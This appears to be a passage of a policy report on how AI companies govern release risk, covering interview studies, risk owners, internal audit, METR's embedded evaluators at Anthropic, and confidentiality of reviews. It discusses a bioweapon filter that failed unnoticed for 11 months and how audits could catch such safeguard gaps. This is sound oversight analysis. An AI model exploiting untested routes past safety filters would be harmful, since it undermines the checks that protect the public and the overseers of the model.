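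METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access.

### What staff told interviewers before 2025

Interviews can explain why a company launches a product despite an internal warning. The best-known interview studies predate 2025, and most of their participants worked on AI ethics in ordinary products, so the findings reflect an earlier stage of the responsible-AI role.

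Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners. Many worked in organisations where nobody was clearly accountable for responsible AI, incentives rewarded other work, and managers acted mainly under outside pressure. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed employees whose job was to build ethical principles into technology products. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers set numerical goals, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these employees relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk.

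The GPT-4o launch fits this description closely, even though it came later and at a company with a much more formal process. The testers had only a feeling to set against the product trial's figures. This suggests that the problem has persisted in at least one company, but the earlier interview studies were too small to show how common it was even at the time.

Some of the conditions have changed since. Anthropic's officer has formal power over releases, and California now protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers. New interviews could show whether people in these jobs feel able to use these powers and protections. Stelling and colleagues suggest interviews as one way to find out how closely companies follow their own documents.

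### Four remedies and who has adopted them

Banks and other high-risk businesses try to separate the people who take a risk from the people who judge it. Four proposals for AI companies follow this pattern. Three are risk owners, separate oversight and internal audit, which match roles in the EU's Code of Practice, described earlier. The fourth is an outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

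The table draws on the 2025 frameworks that SaferAI scored and on the arrangements described in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Who has adopted it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Microsoft gives named senior executives authority over risk; xAI said it would designate owners | The owner may also want the launch |
| Separate oversight | OpenAI has a safety committee on its nonprofit's board; Naver gives final decisions to its board or risk committee; G42 has a governance board of senior managers | The overseers depend on what management tells them |
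| Internal audit | Microsoft places its framework under independent internal audit; G42 and Anthropic promise narrower checks | An audit may cover paperwork and never test a safeguard |
| Outside procedural review | G42 promises one every year; Anthropic has one about once a year | A company can follow every step and still make a bad decision |

Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best treatment of each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. It would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, but only 28% on analysing risk, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting practices that others already use, whereas nobody in the industry yet seems to have a good way of setting limits on risk.

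The high scores outside the leading laboratories call for some caution, however. Companies with less powerful models led on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. For example, a company can easily announce a yearly outside audit when its models pose little danger.

Internal audit looks like the most useful addition at the largest developers. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, as described earlier, were off for one group of users for 11 months before the company noticed. An auditor who only read the policy would have missed this, because the policy was fine. To find the fault, an auditor would have had to send forbidden requests through each route into the models and check whether the filter caught them. Suppose there are 100 routes and an auditor tests ten at random every month. The chance of missing one faulty route for 11 months is about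 31% (0.9¹¹). Testing 20 a month cuts it to about 9% (0.8¹¹).

Separating the job of making decisions from the job of challenging them is harder, even in written policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of the two Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to do. An officer who did both would have to judge their own work. Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which is hardly independent.

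### How independent the outsiders are

In October 2026, Anthropic went further than a procedural review and began giving a METR team the kind of access that employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive material, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes both terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

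This is a change from 2025, when all twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study scored 0% on letting outside evaluators report without interference. It is also a change from METR's October review, whose terms would have let Anthropic suppress it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubted that METR is a sufficient check, arguing that it has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules that govern accountants.

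The point about authority is stronger. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot remove them. The criticism that METR is too close to Anthropic fits less well with what METR has published, since a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have called its report far from adequate. The ties could still have subtler effects, such as on which questions METR thinks to ask.

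Newman and colleagues want outsiders involved earlier, in deciding which risks are intolerable. They point out that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their own products' safety, and they do not consider groups funded almost entirely by AI developers independent. Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. It wrote in its July 2026 policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until such a body exists, Anthropic's own executives make that decision.

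### Cost, speed and confidentiality

The objection that internal review is too expensive is most convincing for small companies. A start-up with one model may have nobody to spare for a separate risk office, and people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce. For this reason, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The objection is much weaker for large developers that spend billions on computing power and can afford an audit department.

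Every extra approval delays useful products and can also delay a repair to a dangerous one. Rigid rules may also become outdated. Amodei defended Anthropic's February rewrite, and the separate framework it uses for legal compliance, by saying that the company needed flexibility. But some of the remedies don't slow a launch. Auditors can test safeguards throughout the year, and a risk owner can do much of the work while engineers are still training the model. Where a check does take time, the delay may be small compared with the harm from a mistake. OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, which a slightly longer trial with sceptical testers might have prevented.

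Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. An outsider who publishes everything could help attackers or rival developers, but if they publish too little, readers have to take the conclusion on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden material had several plausible readings, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

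The more a company redacts, the more readers have to trust the reviewer, so doubts about METR's independence matter more. The company could partly address this by letting a second reviewer, or a regulator such as the AI Office, read the full version and confirm that the public summary is fair.

A simpler measure would avoid all three objections. Each year, companies could publish how many launches their reviewers refused, delayed or changed, with a sentence explaining why where confidentiality allows. Microsoft already counts its reviews, so counting their outcomes would cost little, and it would not delay launches or help competitors.
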